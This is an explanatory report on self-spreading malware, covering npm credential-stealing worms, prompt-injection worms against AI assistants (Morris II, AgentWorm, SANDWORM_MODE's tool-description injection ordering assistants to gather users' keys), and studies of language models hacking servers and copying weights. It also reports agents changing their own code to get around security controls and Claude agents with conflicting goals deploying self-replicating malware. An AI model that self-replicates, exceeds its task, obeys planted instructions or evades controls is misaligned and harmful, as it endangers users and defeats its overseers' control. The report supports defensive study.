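Malware that rewrites its own code evolves by natural selection, as organisms do, only if its copies differ from one another, pass some of their differences on to their own copies, and leave more or fewer copies because of those differences. Fred Cohen's definition of a virus allowed copies to differ from the original but required none of these conditions. In *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011), Iliopoulos, Adami and Szor examined whether malware could undergo Darwinian evolution, when malware writers still relied largely on polymorphic and metamorphic engines.

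A small difference between copies can have a large effect if later copies inherit it. Suppose an ordinary copy of a virus leaves one new copy on average, while a variant that scanners often miss leaves 1.2. If the two start equally common and the variant passes on its advantage, it will be about 38 times as common after 20 generations (1.2²⁰ ≈ 38). If every copy instead gets a new random appearance, a copy whose parent escaped the scanner is no more likely to escape than any other, so the virus gets no better at evading scanners.

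Most polymorphic viruses fail this test because the engine writes each new decryptor from scratch. Metamorphic viruses come closer because each copy rewrites its parent's code, so some changes can accumulate, and scanners remove the versions they recognize. But the engine is meant to preserve what the code does. Selection could favor versions that look different, but new abilities would arise only if the engine made a mistake.

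PROMPTFLUX's design met more of the conditions for evolution. It was supposed to copy itself to other drives, each rewrite would have started from the previous version, and a model can change what a program does as well as how it looks. It still did not evolve, because there was no spreading population of copies for selection to act on. Rewriting the whole script every hour might also have hindered evolution, since the next rewrite could easily have removed whatever made a version hard to detect.

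Malware families improve over the years, and new versions inherit most of their code from old ones. FunkSec's seven versions are an example over a very short period. A person decides what to change and which version to release, so the process is closer to product development or breeding than to natural selection. A language model speeds up the process, but a person still does the selecting. When an AI agent rewrites its own tools during ordinary work and keeps the changes that help, it does some of the selecting itself, whether or not anyone intended harm.

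The closest known case to natural selection in malware happened by accident. In the 1990s, many viruses spread as macros, small programs stored inside Microsoft Word documents. Word sometimes damaged a macro while copying it. Most such damage would stop a virus from spreading, but some damaged viruses still worked and passed the damage on, and antivirus researchers had to catalog them as new variants. These viruses varied, inherited their changes and died out if they could no longer copy themselves, so they meet the minimum conditions for evolution. However, there is no public record of these viruses or any other malware developing a useful new ability without a person or a model writing it.

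## Worms that spread through software packages

Worms in npm packages spread by stealing publishing tokens, and one infected more than 400 packages in under four hours. Their code barely changes from one copy to the next, yet they have spread much further than malware that rewrites itself, which has so far spread very little.

### The loop

Suppose the author of the date formatter installs an infected package. Its malicious code, often run by an install script, searches her computer for passwords and tokens. If it finds her publishing token, it looks up which npm packages the token can publish. It downloads the latest release of each one, adds a copy of itself, raises the version number slightly and publishes the result under her name. The date formatter still works, so she and her users have little reason to suspect anything. When another author installs it, the code steals that author's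 token too and infects their packages in the same way.

The attacker has to break in only once, but most installations expose the victim's passwords without spreading the worm further. To spread, the worm needs a victim who also publishes packages and has a suitable token. According to Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026), ChainDrop, the August 2026 worm, used a stolen npm token only if the token could publish packages and skip the second login step, a bypass that npm plans to end for direct releases.

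Worms can also publish through a project's build pipeline. npm can recognize the pipeline and give it a temporary token for each release, so the project doesn't have to store one. According to SC Media, a worm called IronWorm got permission to publish this way. ChainDrop searched the memory of build pipelines for temporary credentials that may never be written to a file. Temporary tokens therefore don't stop a worm from spreading if malicious code is already running in the pipeline.

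Such a worm grows if each stolen token leads, on average, to more than one further theft. As a rough example, suppose a stolen token can publish 40 packages, and each infected package reaches an average of 0.02 new authors with usable tokens before npm removes it. Each theft then leads to an average of 0.8 more, and the worm dies out. If each package reaches an average of 0.05 such authors instead, each theft leads to two more, and the fifth round alone brings 32 thefts. Removing infected packages faster reduces the number of authors each one reaches, and giving each token access to fewer packages reduces the number a thief can infect.

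### From Shai-Hulud to Tensorlake

The first of these worms, Shai-Hulud, is named after the giant sandworms in the *Dune* novels. Several later worms reuse its code or theme.

| Worm | Date | npm packages affected | New feature | Time to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud | September 2025 | More than 180 | Spread from one npm author to another | Quick for CrowdStrike's packages, otherwise unclear |
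| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | November 2025 | 796 | Wiped files if it could not log in or persist | Unclear |
| SANDWORM_MODE | February 2026 | At least 19 | Gave coding assistants a malicious tool | Unclear |
| CanisterWorm | March 2026 | Nearly 50 | Took instructions from a blockchain | Unclear |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | April and May 2026 | 169 in one May wave, 317 in another | Could wipe files if a victim revoked a stolen token | Flagged within 24 hours in the first May wave |
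| Miasma | June 2026 | 57 in the main wave | Also spread directly through source repositories | Many repositories still infected after six days |
| IronWorm | June 2026 | Dozens (37 releases) | Hid inside the Linux operating system | Unclear |
| ChainDrop | August 2026 | At least 444 | Looked up its control address on Ethereum | From 28 minutes to more than seven hours |
| Tensorlake release | October 2026 | 1 | Mostly avoided build pipelines | Detected in about 11 minutes, removed soon after |
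| testmetest | October 2026 | 25, some of them harmless | Used files too large for GitHub's code search | Unclear |

The first Shai-Hulud worm infected at least 25 packages managed by the security company CrowdStrike, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). CrowdStrike said it had removed the packages and replaced its keys, and that its main security product did not use them.

SANDWORM_MODE relied on packages with misspelled names, such as "suport-color" for the popular package "supports-color". These packages worked like the real ones while stealing credentials. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the second stage, which contained the code for spreading, waited 48 to 96 hours on a developer's computer but started at once in a build pipeline. A pipeline's machine may exist for only a few minutes, which would explain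 the difference.

CanisterWorm began spreading on its own partway through the attack. At first, its spreading script needed tokens that the attacker had already stolen. BeyondMachines describes a later version that collected tokens from each new victim and started the script automatically. This version still carried a dummy payload. iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm* (2026) quotes Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido, who thought the attacker was testing the whole chain before adding a real payload.

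Researchers linked CanisterWorm to a group called TeamPCP, which then released Mini Shai-Hulud. That worm infected packages from the software company SAP in April. On 11 May it reached TanStack, a widely used set of web development tools, and Silva of Aikido counted 373 infected releases of 169 packages. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) reports another 637 infected releases of 317 packages in a later wave.

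The day after the TanStack attack, copies of the worm's source code appeared on GitHub, as Akamai reported. Anyone could now adapt a working worm, and the code no longer identified the attacker. Unit 42 traced ChainDrop to the Shai-Hulud code but would not say whether TeamPCP or someone else was running it. Old copies can also return. In September, Aikido found a Shai-Hulud payload that researchers had already documented in four new npm releases, after a gap of 111 days, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

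In October a release of Tensorlake's npm package, which developers use to run AI agents in isolation, contained malicious code designed to start another cycle of infection. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) notes that the isolation did not help, because the code ran on the developer's own machine during installation. The package had about 12,000 weekly downloads, and researchers found the infected release about 11 minutes after it appeared.

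The testmetest worm went unnoticed for longer. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* (2026) reports that the security company SafeDep at first saw only accounts that the attackers controlled. JFrog, another security company, then found infected repositories belonging to real developers, with activity going back to July. The malicious files were about 13 megabytes each, and GitHub's code search does not index files that large. JFrog first found traces in 26 repositories, then checked the same owners' other repositories and found more, for a total of 42 repositories belonging to 11 owners.

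### Stolen credentials without a worm

Two other attacks in the autumn of 2026 used stolen credentials on a larger scale but do not appear to have been package worms. In October an attacker added a credential-stealing script to tens of thousands of GitHub repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (2026) reports that the security company Socket had seen no resulting malicious releases on PyPI or crates.io, the Rust package registry.

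In November an attacker used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to plant another such script. According to iXBT's Russian-language report *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), SafeDep found malicious changes in 8,093 repositories over about 40 hours. In 771 cases the script was set to run when someone installed the project through npm, so it could also reach developers' computers.

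Accounts involved in the October attack were about 1,000 times as likely as others to be involved in the November attack. Aikido did not attribute the two attacks to the same person, because the tools and servers differed. The overlap still suggests that attackers can use credentials stolen in one attack to carry out another, even when the malicious code does not copy itself.

### ChainDrop and its conflicting counts

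On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account of the developer who maintains keyv, a small library for storing data. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, gives a timeline of the attack. The attacker added malicious files to the project at 09:02 UTC, and the project's own build pipeline published them at 09:35 with a valid provenance attestation. About three minutes later, the first infected package from another author appeared.

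According to Datadog, someone using the maintainer's account posted a comment at 09:08 warning that automated changes had added unexpected code and that nobody should publish until it had been investigated. The infected release went out on npm 27 minutes later.

StepSecurity counted 444 packages and 2,212 infected releases between 09:40 and 13:20. Aikido counted 868 packages and 1,381 releases. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* (2026) presents Aikido's release count as a package count in its headline, but quotes Aikido correctly in the article. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) also gives 1,300 as the number of releases.

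Aikido still counted almost twice as many packages as StepSecurity but far fewer releases. Timing does not explain the difference, because Strobes, a security company, dates the count of 868 packages to 11:37 UTC, before StepSecurity's period ended. Aikido and StepSecurity probably saw different releases or used different rules for what counted as infected.

Likhith attributes the large number of releases to the worm republishing dozens of old versions of some packages. However, Datadog and Microsoft found that the worm's code copies only the latest version. Repeated infection could account for some of the difference, because if several infected machines can publish the same package, each may add another infected release. Unit 42 saw a newer version of one infected package appear after six minutes and another 70 minutes later.

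The number of packages also overstates how many authors lost control of their accounts. Of the 444 packages StepSecurity counted, 11 came from the keyv maintainer and 407 belonged to 14 named groups on npm, including 141 in the group of the software company ServiceTitan. The other 26 belonged to no group. Even if each of those had a different owner, the worm had spread to at most about 40 publishers besides the keyv maintainer. One token may have been enough to compromise all 141 ServiceTitan packages.

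In some cases, ChainDrop also put a victim's GitHub token, lightly disguised, into a public message on GitHub, where other copies of the worm could find and use it. The worm also contained a routine meant only for the pipeline that publishes a JavaScript package for the search software OpenSearch. In any other pipeline of that project, the worm would quit without stealing anything. Unit 42 did not see the routine run.

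### Persistence in editors and coding agents

Deleting an infected package does not remove everything the worm has added. Code editors and coding agents can automatically run commands from a project's settings file when someone opens the project or starts a session. Developers use these commands to set up the project, but a worm can add one that starts its own code.

ChainDrop added such entries for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and for Visual Studio Code, a popular editor. Because the settings are part of the project, they can also infect the computer of a colleague who downloads the project but never installs the npm package. With the right credentials, the worm could add the files to up to 50 branches, or parallel versions, of a repository.

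The feature worked for Visual Studio Code but not for Claude Code. Each entry ran a small loader, which then looked for the main malicious file in its own folder. Unit 42 found that the worm had put that file only in the Visual Studio Code folder.

Miasma relied on this method more heavily. In one part of its June attack, it skipped npm and added its code directly to source repositories, along with entries that made five developer tools run it. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) found that the change was described as a dependency update but updated no dependencies. SafeDep listed 123 infected repositories on 5 June, and 70% were still infected when it checked again six days later, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* (2026). Much of the code was on side branches, which GitHub's code search does not cover.

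npm can withdraw an infected package for everyone, but each repository has to be cleaned separately, and its owner may not know about the infection. Older copies of a package cause a similar problem. After ChainDrop, Unit 42 found a system whose owners had gone back to the latest clean version. The infected one could still be in saved copies and in lockfiles, the files that record exactly which version of each dependency a project uses. A machine that followed such a lockfile would keep the infected version.

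### Control addresses on a blockchain

Most malware that steals data needs an address to send it to. If the address is written into the code, defenders can block it or have it shut down. Malware can instead look up the current address in a record on a *blockchain*, a public database copied across many independent computers. Anyone can read the record, but only its owner can change it, and no single company can delete it.

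CanisterWorm used the Internet Computer, a blockchain whose programs are called canisters. The researchers who found it had not seen malware use a canister this way before. ChainDrop used Ethereum, a much larger blockchain, and tried dozens of public services that could read the record, so blocking one of them would not have stopped the lookup.

The operator used this ability during the attack, registering a new web domain on the afternoon of 4 August and changing the Ethereum record to point to it. This required no update to the infected machines. Unit 42 saw the first connection to the new domain less than an hour after its registration, and related traffic from networks on four continents over about the next 19 hours.

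The server at that address could also send the worm new code to run, so the operator could have changed what the worm did on machines it had already infected. Unit 42 sent the server fake stolen data to see what it would return, and received an empty reply. The empty reply does not rule out the operator sending code to selected victims.

A blockchain record also helps investigators. They can watch it for new addresses to block and see the payments that funded it. Unit 42 traced the operator's money to an account at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which Unit 42 considers the best lead to the operator's identity. The stolen data still has to go to an ordinary server, which defenders can block once they know its address.

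### Wiping files when a victim revokes a token

People usually revoke a stolen token so that it no longer works. Some of these worms exploit that response by leaving a small program on the victim's computer that keeps checking whether a stolen GitHub token still works, every 60 seconds in Mini Shai-Hulud's case. If the token stops working, the program can run code that deletes the victim's files.

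Two earlier worms were designed to wipe files when they were no longer useful to the attacker. Shai-Hulud 2.0 tried to delete every file the user could change in their home folder if it failed to log in or make itself persistent, according to IT Pro. SANDWORM_MODE had a similar function for when it lost access to GitHub and npm, but its developers had switched it off. The token monitor differs because a careful victim can set off the damage by following standard advice.

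It is less clear whether ChainDrop could do this. Microsoft found that the worm tried to install the monitor under certain conditions. Likhith warned victims that the worm did install it. Unit 42 decrypted the installer but found nothing in the worm that ran it. All three examined the same file, so their disagreement is about what its heavily disguised code does. Likhith advises removing the monitor before revoking any tokens, which is safer whichever analysis is right, provided it does not delay the revocation for long.

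Revoking the token may not be enough either. In the November attack, the script could use temporary credentials from a build pipeline to create permanent keys for the victim's cloud services. Those keys would still work after the victim replaced every password and token the attacker stole.

### Victims and losses

*ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the widely reported figure of two billion monthly installs, which is how often people and machines normally download the affected packages, not the number of infections.

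Developers download keyv, the most famous package on the list, about 154 million times a week, but its infected release may have infected relatively few people. That release was version 6.0.0. A change in the first number marks a large update, and most programs automatically accept only small ones. Strobes found that none of the existing programs it checked would have accepted 6.0.0 automatically. The greater danger came from small updates to related packages, such as version 13.0.20 of cacheable-request.

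That release was available for about 28 minutes, according to Likhith's timeline. The package has about 34 million downloads a week, or roughly 94,000 in an average 28 minutes. Probably far fewer machines were infected, because many of those downloads would have been older versions and some machines do not run install scripts. Saved copies of it may have caused a few more infections later.

The directly observed numbers are much smaller. Unit 42 saw ChainDrop run in ten separate customer environments. It also found 453 public repositories with the worm's label for stolen data, but they belonged to only five accounts, which it calls possible victims. The oldest repository dated from 11 May, nearly three months before the attack, so some may have come from an earlier worm. The more than 19,000 repositories reported for Shai-Hulud 2.0 included some that the attackers had created, so they do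 not represent 19,000 victims.

These figures are minimums, because a security company sees only its own customers and whatever is public, and a victim may never notice the theft. The evidence for November's attack is firmer, since Aikido established that the malicious script had run in at least 1,806 repositories. But the attacker usually reversed the changes within minutes, and the records of the script's activity disappeared too.

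Financial losses are harder to trace, because someone may use a stolen password weeks later in an unrelated attack. In one case, Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, said that Shai-Hulud 2.0 had probably exposed the credentials that thieves used in December 2025 to steal about $8.5 million from its users.

### The part that AI plays

AI tools are a target. SANDWORM_MODE stole keys for nine companies' language models, and IronWorm looked for keys from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) found that ChainDrop searched for the credentials of several coding agents. Some infected packages also imitated AI tools, including one named "claud-code".

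Worms also hide in AI tools, as with the startup entries for Claude Code. The program that runs the agent reads the settings and executes the command, as an ordinary editor does, without any decision by a language model.

Attackers have also used the name of an AI model as a disguise. ChainDrop labeled its changes to repositories as the work of "claude", which looks normal in a project where a coding agent often makes changes. IronWorm's operator attributed some changes to Claude and gave them dates up to 13 years in the past, long before Claude existed. GitHub's records showed that the changes came from the hijacked account.

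There is little evidence that AI wrote the worms. Unit 42 judged with moderate confidence that a language model had written a script in the first Shai-Hulud, based on the script's comments and emojis. But people also write comments and use emojis, and one script is a small part of a worm. A name in a project's history proves little either, as the false "claude" labels show. Attackers may well have used models to write later versions, since many programmers now do, but the finished code might not show it.

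SANDWORM_MODE came closest to using AI to operate. It added a malicious tool server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other AI assistants. A tool server is a program that gives an assistant extra tools. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026), the descriptions of the server's three tools contained a prompt injection that told the assistant to collect the user's keys and passwords for the worm to send out later. An assistant that followed these instructions would have carried out part of the theft, but it is not known how often this happened. The worm also had ordinary code for stealing credentials.

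The same worm could use a language model running on the victim's computer to rewrite its code and make it harder to recognize, but its developers had switched that function off too. It did not need a model to spread. Like ChainDrop, it followed a fixed procedure, searching for usable credentials and using them to infect any projects they gave access to.

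## Worms that plan their own attacks with a language model

A worm that follows a fixed procedure can enter only the machines its author prepared for. The Morris worm had only a few ways in, so an administrator who closed them all was safe from it. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017, exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. A worm that uses a language model could examine each machine it reaches, look for a weakness and write an attack to fit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the two approaches "encoded logic" and "generated logic". Patching one flaw may not stop a worm that generates its attacks, because it can look for another.

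### Prompts that copy themselves

The earliest AI worms attacked AI applications and did not plan their attacks. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, named after the 1988 worm. It was a prompt injection emailed to assistants that store incoming messages and retrieve relevant ones when drafting a reply. When an assistant retrieved the malicious message, the injected prompt caused the model to copy the prompt into the reply and add private information from the user's mail. The reply then spread the prompt to the next assistant.

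The researchers ran the tests on email programs they had built themselves, using 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. According to Matsuoka, in one setup about one in five messages from an infected assistant infected a new assistant. Over a chain of 20 assistants, the copying and theft worked nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The stolen information went to other people in the chain, not to the attacker. The researchers also built a detector that looked for replies suspiciously similar to incoming messages. It caught every malicious message in their test data, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%.

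AgentWorm, from 2026, used OpenClaw, an existing agent program. A single message made an agent write malicious instructions into its own startup file, follow them after each restart and pass them to other agents. The whole sequence worked in 63% of 2,250 trials. Agents that were blocked from running the harmful command could sometimes still infect others. Running the agent in an isolated environment, where it could not alter its real startup file, stopped the infection completely in the tests. The most specific written warning to the agent only cut the success rate from 65% to 37%.

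### Models that copy themselves to other machines

To copy itself to another computer, a model has to break in, transfer its weights and the software that runs it, and get the copy working. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on parts of this process with a set of tests called RepliBench. They concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but could already do many of the parts.

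Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested the whole process of self-replication by hacking in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave an agent the address of a server running a deliberately flawed web application. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get a login for the server, copy a model onto it and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

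The study covered four kinds of flaw. In a hash bypass, someone can get around a check that relies on hashes. In server-side template injection, the server runs a visitor's text as part of a page template, and in SQL injection the text reaches the database as a command. Broken access control means that the application fails to check what a visitor is allowed to do. All ten models faced the hash bypass, with these results:

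| Model | Weights it copied | Runs refused | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
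| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' systems and have no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Only the Qwen models copied themselves.

Breaking in was often easier than replicating. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, was much better at transferring the model and getting it to run.

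Counting refusals as failures would lower the success rate for the largest Qwen model from 19% to 7%. But anyone who downloads an open model can train it not to refuse, so the higher figure better reflects what a determined attacker could do.

Air and colleagues then had copies of the largest Qwen model attack further machines with different flaws. Excluding refusals, 9% of runs succeeded on the second machine and 6% on the third. With one attempt at each step, all three steps would succeed about once in 1,000 tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). Still, in a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It received one prompt and no further human help.

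### A worm that adapts to each machine

The agents in the earlier study received the address of each target, but Guan and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto, tested whether a worm could navigate a varied network on its own. They built FakeCorp, an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that included Linux and Windows systems and simulated internet-connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, either a publicly documented software flaw or a mistake such as a default password. The worm started on one machine with no information about the network and ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated the experiment 15 times.

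The worm used an unaltered open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single high-end graphics processor. Earlier evaluators had judged such models too weak for this kind of attack. Guan and colleagues argue that the models could reason well enough but lacked specialized knowledge. They therefore wrote software that gave the model relevant information at each stage and kept a record of what it had found and tried.

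On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took over 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. In the longest chains, the copies reached a seventh generation.

The paper also states that the worm took over 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats this figure. But the worm took over 23.1 of 33 machines, which is 70.0%. The 73.8% matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, so it describes how often the worm took over a machine after identifying a vulnerability. The paper's figure for infected machines, 61.8%, is correct.

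Single attempts were much less reliable than these totals suggest. The worm identified the weakness in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%, mostly because the model made errors in the attack code. It made up for this by trying again, often from a different copy. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, four attempts would take over about 90% of machines. The worm took over only 70% in a week, which suggests that some machines were much harder than others and that repetition helped less there. It had particular trouble with web applications and Windows systems.

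A copy on a machine with a suitable graphics processor was meant to start its own language model and share it with copies on weaker machines. No company could stop such a worm by closing an account, as Google did with PROMPTFLUX. However, the researchers had only 30 processors, so in the 15 main runs all the copies used a pool that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured processor in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). The main runs therefore show how the worm spreads when computing power is available, and a real worm might spread more slowly.

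The worm sometimes changed its own code without being told to, in order to get around security controls on a machine. The researchers could no longer rely on its logs, so they also checked each machine directly. They put the containment controls outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not alter them.

### When an outbreak grows

The *reproduction number*, *R*, is the average number of new infections that one infection causes. If each copy of a worm tries each of its targets once, *R* is the number of targets multiplied by the chance of infecting each one. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, a copy that can reach two targets causes 0.66 new infections on average, and a copy that can reach four causes 1.32.

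When *R* is below one, each generation is smaller than the last. At 0.66, the expected total, including the first machine, is 1 + 0.66 + 0.66² + … = 1/(1 − 0.66), or about three machines.

At 1.32, the tenth generation alone has about 16 new infections on average (1.32¹⁰ ≈ 16). Growth is not certain, because the first few copies may all fail. With four targets each and independent attempts, there is about a 45% chance that the outbreak dies out early. Otherwise it continues until new targets become scarce. If the targets are random machines in a large vulnerable population, the share infected in the end, *z*, satisfies

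*z* = 1 − *e*^(−*Rz*)

For *R* = 1.32, *z* is about 44%. In a population of 10,000 vulnerable machines, an outbreak would thus infect about three machines if each copy could reach two targets, but could infect about 4,400 if each copy could reach four.

The 33% success rate comes from only 48 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%. With four targets, that puts *R* between about 0.9 and 1.9, so it is unclear whether the worm would spread even under the conditions of the test. Later steps may also be harder. At the 6% rate the larger Qwen model achieved on the third machine, a copy would need about 17 targets to push *R* above one, though repeated attempts would lower that number.

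The Toronto experiment cannot settle the question either. Its average run had 21.4 copies, including the first, and they caused 20.4 infections, or 0.95 per copy. But every copy except the first has exactly one parent, so the average over a finished outbreak is always just under one, no matter how fast the outbreak grew. Estimating *R* requires counting infections early, before the worm runs short of machines to infect.

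### Two groups that infect each other

A single average can also hide growth that depends on infections passing between different kinds of machines. Matsuoka illustrates this with two groups of AI agents. Networked agents can write to shared files or send messages. The other agents are mostly isolated but still read some of what the networked agents produce. The numbers below are invented, and each is the average number of lasting new infections one infected agent causes before someone removes it.

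| Source of infection | New infections among networked agents | New infections among isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| One networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The infection would die out within either group alone. Suppose 100 networked agents and no isolated ones are infected at the start. The networked group alone would have 75 new infections in the next generation, then 56, then 42. With infection between the groups, the totals for both groups are 115, 126 and 138. Some infections pass from the networked agents to the isolated ones and back, which more than makes up for the decline within each group.

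If *a* and *d* are the rates within the two groups and *b* and *c* the rates between them, the long-run growth factor is

(*a* + *d* + √((*a* − *d*)² + 4*bc*)) / 2

With these numbers, the growth factor is 1.092, so each generation is eventually about 9% larger than the last and the outbreak doubles in about eight generations. When *a* and *d* are both below one, the infection grows only if *bc* is greater than (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*). Here *bc* is 0.22 and (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*) is 0.1375, so the condition is met.

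Matsuoka then supposes that the operators isolate messages, quarantine imported files, stop agents from altering their own settings and remove infections faster. The rates within the groups fall to 0.35 and 0.12, those between them to 0.08 and 0.10, and the growth factor to 0.381. Lowering only the two rates between the groups would be enough to stop the growth in this example, since the growth factor would be about 0.77. The other measures would make the outbreak die out sooner.

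### How much the laboratory conditions matter

FakeCorp was easy to attack because every machine had a weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran security software. If only one in four reachable machines had a usable weakness, an *R* of 1.32 would fall to 0.33. Trevor Horwitz, chief information security officer at TrustNet, told TechTarget that real company networks are "messy", with inconsistent configurations and security tools that would make it harder for a worm to spread.

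Evidence that AI agents can break into real networks has weakened this objection. Guan and colleagues cite an experiment in which ARTEMIS, a system of AI agents, outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a university's live network. In the summer of 2026, agents broke out of tests and got into real companies' systems. But none of these agents had to install a working copy of itself on one real machine after another, as a worm must.

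A bigger gap in the evidence is whether such a worm could avoid detection. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would hide the worm, and it produced recognizable network traffic and reused stolen passwords in a regular pattern. It also needed hundreds of requests to the language model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network, so a company that monitored its machines would have had time to respond.

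Many companies might not notice a worm in time. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which the median time to detect an intrusion was ten days, whereas each copy of their worm took 30 to 60 minutes. The largest Qwen model required a transfer of about 119 gigabytes, which is conspicuous on an office computer but normal at a company that works with AI models. Neither study tested its worm against active defenders, so it is unknown how well a newer model could hide a worm from them.

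The need for graphics processors once limited such a worm to a small share of machines. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one high-end processor, while the older and larger Qwen model in the same study needs two. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic tested cheap consumer devices and found that a model with nine billion parameters could get a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

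Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, together produced only 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. Anthropic also tested replication across eight simulated Android devices that had been left open to remote control. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, installed a working model on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, so it did not copy itself. No smaller model completed the whole task alone.

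Both halves of the problem are therefore partly solved, but no single model has done both. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A worm on cheap devices might take days to double its number of copies, but one that doubled every three days would grow from one device to about 1,000 in a month, with no central server to shut down. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Ordinary worms already spread through such devices without carrying a language model.

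Newer models have done the most to weaken the objection that these worms can exploit only known flaws. Security experts in Page (2026), *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, pointed out that the Toronto worm chose and combined known attacks rather than inventing new ones. That was never a severe limit, since most real attacks exploit known flaws or careless configuration. The worm could also use information published after its model's training. Given public reports on flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, it took full control of three affected machines in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). A company that takes weeks to install patches would be exposed to such a worm in the meantime.

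AI models can now find unknown flaws too. Anthropic's Mythos had found more than 10,000 by the time the Toronto study came out, according to Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May Google identified what it believed to be the first attack code developed with AI help for a previously unknown flaw. A worm could not carry Mythos with it, because Anthropic has not released the weights, and a worm that used Mythos through an account would lose access if Anthropic closed the account. Gary McGraw, head of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Fortune (2026) that he considered the Toronto result "bigger than Mythos" because it required only a generic model that anyone can download.

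### Cases outside the laboratory

No worm that plans its own attacks with a language model is known to have spread outside a laboratory. This is only moderate evidence that none has, because a worm that spread slowly among poorly monitored devices could go unnoticed for some time.

The closest known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Hacker News reports that Claude Code did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing attack code and moving through victims' networks. People stepped in at a few decision points, and the agent did not copy itself to the machines it entered. Worms that use stolen publishing tokens have copied themselves across hundreds of packages, but no language model planned their attacks.

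A self-copying program could also come from an agent that no attacker controls. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model conflicting goals for the same software, and the copies used self-replicating malware against one another.

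## AI agents that change themselves or exceed their task

Software can do great damage without an attacker or any AI. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to stock exchanges in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million as a result. In its 2013 order against the firm, the US Securities and Exchange Commission traced the loss to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

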